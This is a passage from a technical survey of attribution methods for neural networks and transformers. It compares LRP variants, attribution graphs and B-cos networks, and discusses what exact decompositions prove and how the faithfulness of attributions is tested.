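Each of these matrices describes the model only at the input it was computed for. Golden writes that a short distance away in embedding space the detached Jacobian "will be extremely different", and calls the model pointwise linear rather than piecewise linear. Golden argues that real inputs are always whole tokens, so nobody needs to know what happens at an embedding slightly different from that of "bridge". This is reasonable for tiny changes. But people often want to know what would happen if a word were different, and the matrices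 for the original prompt can't be used to predict that, because replacing "Marin" with another place name changes every gate and attention weight that depends on it.

### How LRP methods divide a product

Freezing one factor of a product gives all the credit to the other factor. LRP researchers have handled products in different ways, which changes the attributions.

Ali and colleagues found that attention and normalisation were the two operations that most seriously violated LRP's conservation requirement. They therefore freeze the attention weights and the normalisation denominators, which turns both operations into weighted sums to which the basic LRP rule applies. They use ordinary derivatives for everything else, so a model with GELU keeps the error that comes from GELU's slope.

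Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that freezing the weights avoids the problem of explaining the softmax. Their method divides each product equally between its factors, which they justify with the Shapley value for a baseline of zero. If both factors start at zero, setting the first to its actual value changes nothing, and then setting the second to its actual value produces the whole product. Averaging over the two orders gives each factor half.

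In attention, half of the relevance therefore goes to the values and half to the weights. The weights' half continues back through the softmax to the queries and keys. Like Arras and colleagues, Achtibat and colleagues treat the softmax as having a kind of bias, which absorbs some relevance. If sᵢ is a score, pᵢ its attention weight and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight, the score receives

sᵢ · (Rᵢ − pᵢ · total relevance of the weights)

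A score is itself a product of a query and a key, so each of them gets half of the result. For the small attention head, the methods give the following numbers, rounded to two decimals:

| | Token with 2 | Token with 1 | Query | Softmax bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.86 | 0.07 | 0.20 | | 2.12 |
| Attention weights frozen | 1.46 | 0.27 | 0 | | 1.73 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 1.73 |

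Each of the last two rows adds up to the output. AttnLRP gives the query some credit but also assigns 44% of the output to a bias that does not correspond to any model parameter.

In AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues use the same rule for normalisation as Ali and colleagues, and derive it from deep Taylor decomposition with a reference point of zero. For weighted sums, they use the epsilon rule in language models, but they use the gamma rule in vision transformers because attributions there are visibly noisy.

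Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combine the two approaches. They freeze the attention weights, as Ali and colleagues do, but split gated products in half:

| Operation | Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Weights frozen | Half to weights, half to values | Weights frozen |
| Normalisation | Denominator frozen | Same result | Denominator frozen |
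| Activation function | Ordinary slope | f(z)/z | f(z)/z |
| Gated product | Ordinary derivatives | Half to each factor | Half to each factor |

Software can split a product by replacing it with half of itself plus a frozen copy of that half. The value stays the same, but its derivatives are halved, which cancels the double counting. In the SwiGLU unit with sums of 2 and 3, this assigns 2.64 to each sum, provided the gate inside the Swish is frozen too. If the gate isn't frozen, the first sum gets half of 6.54 and the total is too high. Golden instead freezes the whole Swish factor, so the first sum gets nothing and the second gets 5.28.

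RelP uses these rules to estimate the effect of replacing an internal component's value with its value from another text, rather than to explain the output in terms of the input tokens. To improve on the gradient times input estimate of this effect, it replaces the derivative with the LRP coefficient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation with the true effects from 0.006 to 0.956. Arora and colleagues describe AttnLRP and RelP as manual modifications of backpropagation within gradient times input.

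Ordinary derivatives are unreliable for changes this large, and freezing removes some of their variation. Experiments are needed to tell whether the frozen coefficient predicts a large change better, because an exact sum does not guarantee that it does.

### Attribution graphs

A detached Jacobian maps the input directly to the output without showing the steps in between. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built for language models in 2025, use frozen factors to recover intermediate steps.

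The method replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a wider network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input while keeping most of its hidden units at zero. These hidden units are the features of the graph, and researchers can often say what each one responds to. Transcoders make errors, so the method stores the difference from the real MLP output and adds it back. It also freezes the attention weights and the normalisation denominators. The altered model still returns the original output on the given input.

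Before the ReLU, the value of the feature being explained is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, stored errors, input embeddings and biases. Each earlier feature contributes its own value multiplied by a coefficient, and one backward pass computes all of these coefficients. Repeating the calculation for the most influential earlier features produces a graph in which each edge is one contribution.

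During the backward pass, the method treats MLP outputs as constants. An edge therefore measures only the direct effect of one feature on another, through the residual stream and attention. If a feature acts through a second feature, the graph represents the two steps as separate edges. The detached Jacobian would merge them into one number.

The stored errors count as sources in the graph, so the sum is exact even when the transcoders are poor, although much of it would then come from error terms that nobody can interpret. Researchers remove small contributions to make the graph readable, which leaves part of the sum unexplained. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, extended the method to image generators that combine a text stream with an image stream. Their pruning removed about nine tenths of the edges and raised the average relative error by about 4 percentage points.

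### Credit for deciding where to attend

Freezing the attention weights treats them as constants, so the decomposition doesn't show why they have the values they do. Ali and colleagues note that the query becomes disconnected and implicitly gets a relevance of zero. In the small attention head, changing the query from 1 to −1 would swap the two weights and lower the output from 1.73 to 1.27, but the frozen decomposition gives the query a relevance of 0 in both cases.

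The omission matters most when the hard part of the task is finding the right token. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues test RelP on sentences such as "After Tom and Anna went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Anna". The second "Tom" makes "Anna" the right answer. If it affects the output by directing attention towards "Anna", a frozen decomposition credits "Anna" for being copied but gives the second "Tom" no credit for directing attention there.

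Frozen gates raise the same problem, and an experiment by Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, suggests it can be large. They studied VideoMamba, a video classifier that is not a transformer but reads a clip's tokens one after another and accumulates information in a recurrent state. Its blocks multiply their result by a gate, as SwiGLU does. They processed one clip while holding the gates at the values they had taken on another clip. In 88% of pairs on one dataset and 92% on a second, the model predicted the class of the clip that had supplied the gates. When they instead transferred the coefficients that control the recurrent state, this happened in at most 2% of pairs.

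Their own method, READ, freezes this gate and uses it to scale the contributions. They see the experiment as reassurance that READ keeps the part of the block that carries the class information. But because the gate is fixed, READ cannot attribute its effect to the tokens that set it, even though the gates largely determined the predictions in this test. The test covered only 40 pairs of clips per dataset and one architecture.

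Ali and colleagues argue that freezing keeps the total correct and does better in their tests than gradient times input, and that earlier work on recurrent networks had used and justified the same strategy. These points support freezing as a practical choice, but freezing does not recover the missing credit. AttnLRP recovers some of it, but introduces the large bias term in the softmax.

Another option is to use two separate decompositions. One freezes the attention weights and shows what a head copied. The other takes an attention score as its target and shows which parts of the query and key made it high. Because the score is a product of the query and key, this second decomposition again needs a rule for dividing credit between them.

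### Credit for changing only the scale

Trędowicz and colleagues also object to freezing the last normalisation. The classifier normalises the residual stream before computing a logit, so the logit depends on the stream's direction, not its length. They argue that a token should get no credit if it only rescales the stream, because this leaves the logit unchanged. Freezing the denominator gives such a token credit.

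In the example network with an RMSNorm in front, suppose the vector (2, 1) is the sum of a starting vector (1, 0.5) and an update (1, 0.5) from some block. The update doubles the vector, so the normalised result is the same with or without it. But with the denominator frozen, the contributions of x₁ and x₂ total 3.16, and the update's share is half of that, 1.58.

Ordinary derivatives would assign the update a value of 0, because they exclude any change along the current direction of the stream. In VideoMamba, they exclude a part of the classifier's weight vector that makes up 32% to 44% of the vector's length. They are also accurate only for small changes, but the median block moves the stream by 24% of its length, and the first block moves it by 97%.

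READ therefore averages the derivative over the path each block moves the stream along. This is integrated gradients applied to one block at a time, with the stream before the block as the baseline. The blocks' contributions add up exactly to the change in the logit between the first and last states of the stream. An update that only rescales the stream gets a contribution of zero. In the researchers' own tests, this version did better than the frozen version in five of six comparisons.

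One reply is that the two versions measure different things. Trędowicz and colleagues accept that the frozen version decomposes the value of the logit, but they object that it does not follow the direction to which the logit is sensitive. Someone who wants to know what makes up the final vector can reasonably count an update that supplied half of it.

The path-averaged version also depends on the order of the updates. In the example, the starting vector and the update are identical, and either one alone produces the full 3.16. Averaging along the path gives all of it to whichever comes first. If a vector of zeros counts as an output of 0, the Shapley value averages over both orders and gives each 1.58, the same as freezing the denominator. The principle that rescaling deserves no credit is therefore less obvious than it seems, because an update that adds nothing to the output in one order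 can produce all of it in the other.

READ's sum is also not exact for the network as a whole. The tokens' contributions to the recurrent state are exact within a block, but to compute their contributions to the logit, the method assumes that later blocks pass an earlier block's output along unchanged, although they also respond to it. Trędowicz and colleagues list this assumption among the method's limitations and describe the result as a first-order estimate of each token's contribution.

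## What an exact sum does and does not prove

The case for trusting an exact decomposition usually runs like this:

1. The terms add up to the model's output.
2. They come from the model's own operations, not from a second model fitted to imitate it.
3. Each term is therefore that feature's contribution to the prediction.

In a ReLU network, gradient times input and the bias contributions add up to the output, and they come from the network's own operations. Whether the gradient-times-input terms are the features' contributions to the prediction depends on what "contribution" means. If it means "term in this sum", the claim is true by definition and adds no information. People who read a heatmap usually take a contribution to mean more, for example that the model relied on the feature, or that the prediction would have been different without it.

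### Exactness at a single input

Adding up is weak evidence, because every function has an exact decomposition at every input except zero. Multiply the output by the transpose of the input and divide by the input's squared length:

M = f(x)xᵀ / ‖x‖²

Then Mx = f(x), because xᵀx is the squared length. For the example network at (2, 1), M is 2.5 × (2, 1) / 5 = (1, 0.5). The terms are 2 and 0.5, which add up to 2.5 without any bias. But M depends only on the input and the output, so any other function that returns 2.5 at (2, 1) gets the same two terms.

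The same trick works for a language model, with all the token embeddings joined into one long vector x and the output embedding as f(x). Because M reconstructs the output exactly, the tiny reconstruction error that Golden reports doesn't distinguish the detached Jacobian from M. The detached Jacobian's low stable rank is more informative because it comes from the model's weights, whereas M has rank one for every model. But an exact reconstruction would be possible at any rank.

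M is only one of many solutions that give an exact sum. With one output and d inputs, exactness gives a single equation for d coefficients. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so 150,527 of the coefficients can be chosen freely.

Requiring the terms to come from the model's own operations rules out M, but it can still leave several answers. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, 2 and 3. Freezing the second factor assigns 6 to the first input and 0 to the second, freezing the first factor assigns 0 and 6, and splitting the product equally assigns 3 and 3. All three answers are exact and use the model's own multiplication. A principle such as treating both factors alike would select 3 and 3, but that principle comes from outside the model.

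One can also leave the product undivided. In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) write a prediction as the sum of one function per feature, an interaction term and a bias. They find each feature's part by running the network with only that feature active and the others at zero or another baseline. With a baseline of zero, 2 and 3 each produce 0 alone, so both features get 0 and the interaction term gets 6. This sum is also exact, and it seems the most faithful description of a pure product, but it doesn't rank the features.

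### What a ReLU network settles

These objections are weaker for ReLU networks, because their formula is exact throughout a linear region, and only one set of slopes and one total constant can achieve that. M does not meet this requirement. With its coefficients kept at (1, 0.5), M predicts 2.55 at (2, 1.1), while the network returns 2.8.

This still leaves a choice of how to divide the constant and where to put zero on each input's scale. The choice of zero affects the input terms themselves, as Kindermans and colleagues showed by shifting the inputs.

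That reply does not work for transformers. Freezing some of a transformer's factors gives a formula that is exact at one input but generally wrong at nearby inputs, so the terms depend on which factors the researcher chose to freeze.

### Large terms that cancel

Even where the formula is unique and everyone agrees on the zero, the size of a term can be misleading. For example, in the linear model y = x₁ + 1000x₂ − 1000x₃, x₂ and x₃ might be readings from two sensors that always agree. At (2, 1, 1) the terms are 2, 1000 and −1000. Ranking them by size puts x₁ last, although only x₁ affects the output on real inputs, because the other two terms always cancel.

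The large terms are correct in that the output would change by 1000 if one sensor failed and read zero. But that failure never occurs in the data, so the terms are of little use for understanding the inputs the model actually receives.

Cancellation can also happen inside one feature's term. At (1, 1.5), all three hidden units of the example network are active. x₁ adds 2 to the output through h₁ and subtracts 1 through each of h₂ and h₃. Its contribution is therefore 0, and small changes to x₁ do leave the output unchanged. But setting x₁ to zero switches h₂ off and lowers the output from 3.5 to 3.

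### Which output to explain

A classifier's decision depends on how its logits compare, but a decomposition usually explains only one logit. Adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients without changing the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, note that the training loss and its gradients also stay the same, and conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

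*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, an image classifier, by adding the same amount to every logit. That amount is computed from the last pooling layer and multiplied by a constant. The altered network's final outputs match the original's, but attributions based on the logits do not. According to the paper, much of the argument also applies to LRP and DeepLIFT.

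Nobody has to tamper with a network for the choice of output to matter. Give the example network the second class used earlier, with the logit 0.5h₁ − 3h₂ + h₃ + 0.5. At (2, 1), the exact decompositions are:

| Output explained | x₁ | x₂ | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | 2 | 3 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Logit of class 2 | −5 | 3.5 | −3 | −4.5 |
| Class 1 minus class 2 | 7 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 7 |

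In the logit of class 1, x₂ has a larger term than x₁. But x₂ adds even more to the logit of class 2, so it counts slightly against choosing class 1, and x₁ accounts for the whole preference. The last row explains the choice of class 1 because it decomposes the difference between the logits, which stays the same when the same function is added to both. With a thousand classes, there are 999 such differences for each class. Subtracting the average of all the logits from a class's logit gives a single comparison that also stays the same when every logit gains the same function.

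Srinivas and Fleuret then ask why the logit gradients of ordinary networks look sensible, when nothing in the predictions requires it. They hypothesise that a logit also acts as an unnormalised log-probability of the image given the class. The gradient would then reflect what the network has learned about how images of a class look, which isn't the same as what separates one class from another. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by adding a training penalty that brings this implicit image model closer to the data. The gradients became more structured and more explanatory, and making the fit worse had the opposite effect. The penalty reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2% in the main experiment. The changes in the gradients support their hypothesis, which weakens the case for reading a logit's heatmap as the reason for a decision.

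### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions that are complete and linear in their sense can be no better than guessing at how a model responds to changes. In their theorem, a user sees only the attribution and decides between two possible behaviours, such as the output rising or falling with a feature. The success rates the user can guarantee in the two cases add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

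Attributions can add up exactly and still have the wrong sign, even in a model with one feature. Let f(x) = x² − x, with x = 1 and a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The output is 0 and the average baseline output is 0.64. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference, so x, the only feature, gets −0.64. Yet the slope at 1 is +1, so raising x raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise the example to axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable baselines, every complete and linear method gets the sign wrong at least a quarter of the time. Gradient times input at x = 1 equals the slope, so its sign is always right, but it doesn't add up to the required difference.

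The theorems do not cover gradient times input because it does not meet their definition of completeness, although it is linear in their sense. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the output minus the average baseline output for any choice of baseline, and gradient times input uses no baseline. In the example network, its terms add up to 5, whereas a baseline of zeros requires 3. Adding the bias contributions corrects the total, but they are not attributions to features.

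The theorem does not apply to ReLU networks without biases. In these networks, gradient times input equals integrated gradients from zero, so it meets the requirement for that baseline. But the proof also assumes that one can change a model far from the input without changing it nearby. This is impossible in a bias-free ReLU network, because its output at x determines its output along the whole line from zero to x.

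Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for the plain gradient on sufficiently small changes. It also applies to gradient times input when the feature's value is nonzero, because dividing the term by that value recovers the slope. When the value is negative, the term and the slope have opposite signs, which is easy to overlook in a heatmap.

The method is still unreliable for larger changes to the input. Suppose we add a fourth hidden unit to the example network, h₄ = ReLU(1 − x₁), with output weight K. This unit is inactive at (2, 1), so every input and bias term stays the same, and the new unit's bias contributes 0. Removing x₁ by setting it to zero makes h₄ equal to 1 and the output equal to 1.5 + K. This raises the output by 9 if K = 10 and lowers it by 11 if K = −10. The exact decomposition at (2, 1) is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to predict the effect of removing x₁.

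A change does not have to be very large to leave the linear region. In the main experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, a feature changed by at most 10% of its range, yet even the gradient performed close to random guessing on images. For a pixel between 0 and 1, that is a change of at most 0.1, and a change of 0.1 is far more than a typical pixel could move without leaving the linear region in the MNIST network of Lee and colleagues.

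### Definitions that ask for more than a sum

If adding up is not enough, what should an explanation have to do? Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, start from a common definition. Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. They then compare three ways of turning this into a number:

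- **Infidelity** multiplies the attributions by a change in the input, compares the result with the actual change in the score, and averages the squared error over many changes. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** keeps only the features an explanation selects and measures how far the score falls. A small fall is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** deletes the selected features and measures how far the score falls. A large fall is better.

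All three run the model on other inputs, unlike a check of the total. Infidelity distinguishes the gradient from the trivial matrix M. Suppose we set x₁ and x₂ to zero separately and weight the two changes equally. The gradient (1, 3) predicts that the output falls by 2 and 3, but it actually falls by 1 and 3, so the gradient's infidelity is 0.5. M's coefficients predict falls of 2 and 0.5, for an infidelity of about 3.6.

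These measures can also contradict each other. Imagine a model that scores a review 0.6 if it contains "excellent" or "superb", and adds 0.4 if it contains "recommend". The review contains all three words and scores 1. One explanation selects "excellent" and another selects "recommend":

| Word selected | Score with only this word | Sufficiency | Score without this word | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
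| excellent | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| recommend | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

"Excellent" has the better sufficiency and "recommend" the better comprehensiveness, and both measurements are correct. Shanklin and colleagues prove that each pair of the three criteria can rank two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the general definition leaves open what claim about the model the explanation expresses, which comparisons test that claim, and how to combine the results, so someone has to settle these for each particular use. Their case study is US consumer credit, where a lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons. They find that the legal setting justifies some choices in one bank's proposed procedure and leaves others unresolved.

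*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes the intended changes part of the definition. An attribution is faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance ξ, and it must meet two conditions. **Agreement** means that the attribution predicts the effect of each intervention before anyone runs it:

|actual change in the logit − predicted change| ≤ ξ

**Validity** means that training prepared the model for the altered inputs. If the training data had no inputs with a token blanked out, the model's output for such an input may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the token's role.

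By this definition, the same exact decomposition can be faithful for one purpose and unfaithful for another. The example network's formula has perfect agreement within its linear region, but it needs a tolerance of at least 1 if the interventions include setting x₁ to zero. The paper states without qualification that gradient methods violate agreement. This is too strong for small input changes in a ReLU network, but fair for the removals most users have in mind.

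An exact decomposition satisfies two conditions in the paper's fuller definition of an "inherently interpretable" model. The attributed variables must take part in the computation, which the paper calls nativeness, and they must account for a stated share of the output. Arguing from exactness in effect assumes that these two conditions imply agreement.

Exact contributions do predict the effect of removing a variable when nothing nonlinear comes after the attributed variables. In the example network, h₁ contributes 4 to the output, and setting h₁ to zero lowers the output by exactly 4. The language model in the paper, Steerling-8B, uses this design. It computes a layer of human-readable concepts just before the final linear step, so each concept's term can be used to predict the effect of editing that concept. A term can still be misread if its label is incomplete. For example, a variable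 labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, even if its contribution is calculated correctly.

### Training a network whose exact map is readable

In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) accept that a ReLU network's exact linear map is an accurate summary, but observe that people generally can't make sense of it. They change the network instead of the explanation method.

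An ordinary unit computes the dot product of its weights and its input, which equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weight vector w at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B:

output = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|ᴮ · sign(cos(x, w))

With B = 1, this unit is linear. With a larger B, the output shrinks quickly unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights, and reaches its maximum, ‖x‖, only when the directions match. Training rewards large outputs for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

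The output also equals |cos|ᴮ⁻¹ times the ordinary dot product. Treating that multiplier as a constant gives an exact linear map, and the maps of successive layers multiply into one, W(x). These layers have no bias terms to distribute. A black pixel with the value (0, 0, 0) could never contribute, so the network receives each colour value together with 1 minus that value.

*B-cos Networks* reports that on ImageNet, three of four standard architectures lost between 1.1 and 1.9 percentage points of accuracy after conversion, while VGG-11 gained 0.6. Longer training closed the gap for one of the three. Computing time rose by up to 60%. To test the explanations, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for each class fell on the image of that class. W(x) scored close to perfect and higher than every other method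 they tried on the same networks, including gradient times input.

That last comparison matters, because B-cos units do not make the exact sum unique. Scaling the input scales a B-cos unit's output, so by Euler's theorem gradient times input is exact here as well. For a unit with B = 2, weights (0.6, 0.8) and the input (2, 1), the two methods give:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos map, cosine frozen | 1.07 | 0.72 | 1.79 |
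| Gradient times input | 0.72 | 1.07 | 1.79 |

The gradient and the frozen map both use the unit's own operations, but they rank the inputs in opposite orders. Raising x₁ turns the input away from the weights, and only the gradient takes this into account. The grid test, rather than exactness, is a reason to prefer the frozen map for finding objects in images.

*SIC* (2025), a paper on interpretable image classification, defends B-cos explanations without addressing this difficulty. It argues that they satisfy the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for attribution methods, provided W(x) is held fixed while explaining a given input. But fixing the matrix leaves a linear function, which easily satisfies such axioms, so the same argument could be used to defend M.

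Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) offer a better defence in *B-cos GNNs*. They write that the decomposition has content "beyond formal exactness" because a unit responds strongly only when its weights resemble its input, whereas the exact weights of a ReLU network generally have no such interpretation. Experiments can test this claim because it is about what training does to the weights.

Groß and colleagues ran their own experiments on graph networks, which process data such as molecules as nodes and links. In one task, the network must identify which halogen is attached to a benzene ring and in what position, so the right explanation consists of eight known atoms. On such tasks, they report that B-cos explanations matched the known answers better than integrated gradients and two methods designed for graphs, though the B-cos networks were slightly less accurate. But they applied integrated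 gradients to a conventional network, not to the B-cos one, so the better match could mean that the explanations are more faithful or that the B-cos network relies more on the right atoms.

Later work has made B-cos networks easier to obtain. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts networks that are already trained. The converted models are as interpretable as B-cos models trained from scratch and often more accurate, and they need only a fraction of the training. The paper also converts CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts language models and combines the conversion with training for a specific task.

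## How faithfulness is tested and what the tests found

Attributions can easily add up to the correct total, so researchers test them by changing the input, or a value inside the network, and checking whether the output changes as expected from the attributions. The tests differ in what they change, the order of the changes, and what counts as success. These differences can determine which method scores best.

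### Removing features in order of importance

The most common test starts by ranking the features by their attributions. From the top of the ranking down, the tester replaces one feature at a time with a neutral value, such as a black pixel or a zero, until none are left. After each replacement, the tester runs the network again and records the score. With a good ranking the score falls early, so the area under the curve of scores should be small. The test can also start from the bottom of the ranking, in which case a good ranking keeps the score high for as long as possible.

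For the example network at (2, 1), gradient times input ranks x₂ above x₁, and the two orders give these outputs:

| Order of removal | Start | One feature removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top first: x₂, then x₁ | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bottom first: x₁, then x₂ | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The area under the curve is 0.25 for the first row and 1.25 for the second. Many studies report the difference, which is 1 here. The reverse ranking would score −1, and random rankings score 0 on average.

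This result depends only on how a method ranks the features. All six methods in the earlier comparison rank x₂ above x₁, so each scores 1, although their values for x₁ range from 0.17 to 2. The z-plus rule ranks x₁ first and scores −1.

If features are ranked by signed attribution, bottom-first removal starts with the features that supposedly count against the prediction, which should raise the score. A method with wrong signs can therefore do worse than a random ranking. If features are ranked by absolute attribution, signs have no effect.

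The main flaw is that the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. A classifier may misclassify a photograph with a tenth of its pixels blacked out, whether or not those pixels showed the object. Comparing the two removal orders cancels some of this effect, because both remove the same number of features at each step. But the effect also depends on the pattern of removed pixels, which are scattered across the image for a noisy heatmap and grouped in patches for a smooth one.

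### Removing and retraining

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2018 to deal with unfamiliar inputs. The tester replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Such images are no longer unfamiliar to the new network, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried information. Retraining makes a big difference to accuracy. A retrained ImageNet classifier still got about 64% of images right with 90% of the pixels removed at random, compared with about 77% for intact images.

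Because ROAR retrains the network, it no longer tests the one that produced the attributions. Suppose the original network relies on one of two sensors that always agree. An attribution method that correctly identifies this sensor gets no credit, because the retrained network can use the other one. ROAR therefore favours methods that find information that appears nowhere else in the input. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, which keeps accuracy high even when the method found the right pixels.

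### Random sets of features

Ancona and colleagues turned their definition of sensitivity-n into a test. For a given n, they drew many random sets of n features. For each set, they added up the attributions and measured how far the output fell when all n features were set to zero. They then averaged the correlation between the sum and the drop over many inputs and plotted it for different values of n.

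A method does well if its attributions are in the right proportions for sets of that size. This is stricter than requiring the attributions to be in the right order, but correlation ignores scale, so doubling every attribution doesn't change the score. The inputs are still unfamiliar to the network, because removing random sets of pixels leaves a speckled pattern that few real images have.

### Ablation in language models

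Testers of language models usually ablate tokens. Deleting a token would shift the positions of those after it, so most tests replace its embedding with zeros or with the embedding of a padding or end-of-text token. The score is often the log-probability of the correct next token or of a whole stored response. Good results mean that the top-ranked tokens were necessary for the prediction, but the model may react to the unusual replacement as well as to the missing token.

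Tests on internal components, such as attention heads, often use pairs of texts. The correct answer might be "Anna" for the first text and "Tom" for the second. To test whether the top-ranked components are sufficient, the tester runs the model on the first text, gives all the other components the values they take on the second, and checks whether the model still prefers "Anna". Each replacement value is realistic because the model produced it on real text, but the combination of kept and replacement values may never occur in normal use.

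Another approach compares the attributions with a known answer, without changing the input. Arras and colleagues applied decomposition methods to BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3, using sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, so grammar determines which word should matter. This avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it tests the model and the explanation together, so a faithful attribution will fail if the model gets the verb right by using some other clue.

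In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a poor match between LRP scores and known gene regulation came from LRP or from the model. They trained a model to predict how a cell responds when a gene is altered, using simulated cells with 128 genes and known regulatory links. LRP scores for the altered gene's normal activity identified its direct targets only slightly better than chance and did not recover the direction of the effects. Masking the gene and measuring the change in the prediction did no better. The model therefore seems to have made little use of that gene's normal activity, and LRP probably did not cause the poor match.

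### Results on images

In the tests of Ancona and colleagues, scoring each feature by removing it alone did best when small sets of features were removed, as expected, since the method is exact for a single feature. As the sets grew, its performance fell relative to integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which use average slopes that reflect what happens when many features change together. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods behaved alike because the network was nearly linear, as expected from their theory.

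Hooker and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with ROAR. On large photograph collections, the plain gradient and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Only certain methods that use the mean squared gradient or the variance of the gradient across noisy copies of the image did better. The two studies' results on integrated gradients are compatible because ROAR measures how much a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, while the other study measured how the original network responds when pixels are removed.

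Srinivas and Fleuret tested FullGrad with VGG-16 on ImageNet by blacking out the least important pixels first. They chose this order because removing the most important pixels first creates sharp artificial edges. They also ran ROAR on CIFAR-100. In both tests, FullGrad did better overall than the other methods they tried. This may be partly because its maps are smoother. FullGrad adds up many coarse maps, so its least important pixels tend to form large patches of background, whereas those of a noisy gradient map are also scattered across the object.

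FullGrad's usual post-processing did worse than keeping the signs in the digit-flipping test, which comes from the 2017 DeepLIFT paper. The test starts with an image of an 8. The tester subtracts each pixel's attribution for the class 3 from its attribution for the class 8, then erases up to a fifth of the pixels, starting with those that have the largest difference. The result is how far the network's output shifts from 8 to 3. FullGrad's post-processing did worse because it takes absolute values, which hide whether a pixel counts for or against an 8.

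### Plain gradients and LRP on transformers

For transformers, the comparison of gradient times input with its LRP-modified forms begins with AttnLRP in 2024. Achtibat and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on film reviews and Wikipedia text, removing tokens from either end of each method's relevance ranking. Gradient times input did little better than a random order. AttnLRP did best, ahead of the LRP version by Ali and colleagues, which treats the attention weights as constants.

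The single-cell study of November 2026 repeats this comparison on a very different kind of data. Two of its models are versions of Cell2Sentence, a language model that receives a cell as a list of gene names, sorted from most to least active. The third, scGPT, is a transformer that receives each gene's name together with its activity. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's output to recognise cell types, then removed genes from both ends of the ranking and tracked the logit of the predicted type. The scores are the difference between the two areas, so higher is better:

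| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia 410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma 2 2B) | scGPT (blood cells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.60 | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.16 | 0.07 | −1.58 |
| LRP, attention weights frozen | 1.20 | 1.09 | 4.95 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rule | 1.28 | 0.95 | 5.14 |
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Both forms of LRP beat gradient times input by a wide margin on all three models. On the two Cell2Sentence models, gradient times input performed worse than random. Integrated gradients nearly matched LRP on one model but performed very poorly on another.

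The comparison somewhat favours LRP, because the researchers used the same test to choose the combination of LRP rules for each model. But this choice is unlikely to explain the gaps, which are much larger than the differences between the two LRP rows. Those differences are also too small to give a clear reason to prefer one way of handling attention to the other. In the separate model for altered genes, swapping one attention rule for the other left the ranking of genes almost unchanged, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946.

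That model receives the identity of the altered gene through a separate input. When the researchers disabled this input, the correlation between predicted and actual responses fell from 0.506 to 0.035, so the model depended on it. The relevance that LRP assigned to the input had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the changes in the predictions caused by disabling it.

The advantage of LRP is an empirical finding about trained transformers. It doesn't follow from the algebra, and it could be smaller on other models or tasks. Freezing a normalisation's denominator can also make an attribution worse. In the example network with an RMSNorm in front, freezing changed the contribution of x₁ from −1.265 to 1.265. Setting x₁ to zero in this network raises the output from 0.66 to 2.74, so the ordinary derivatives give the correct sign for this removal and freezing reverses it.

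### Size without sign

*Jacobian Scopes* paints a much better picture of plain gradients. Its methods score a token by the length of a gradient with respect to the token's embedding. They differ in what they differentiate:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the logit of a chosen token.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the output embedding's component along the direction that changes the whole distribution over next tokens most.
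- **Temperature Scope** uses the length of the output embedding, which controls how sharply the distribution peaks.

A length is never negative, and none of these scores add up to the output.

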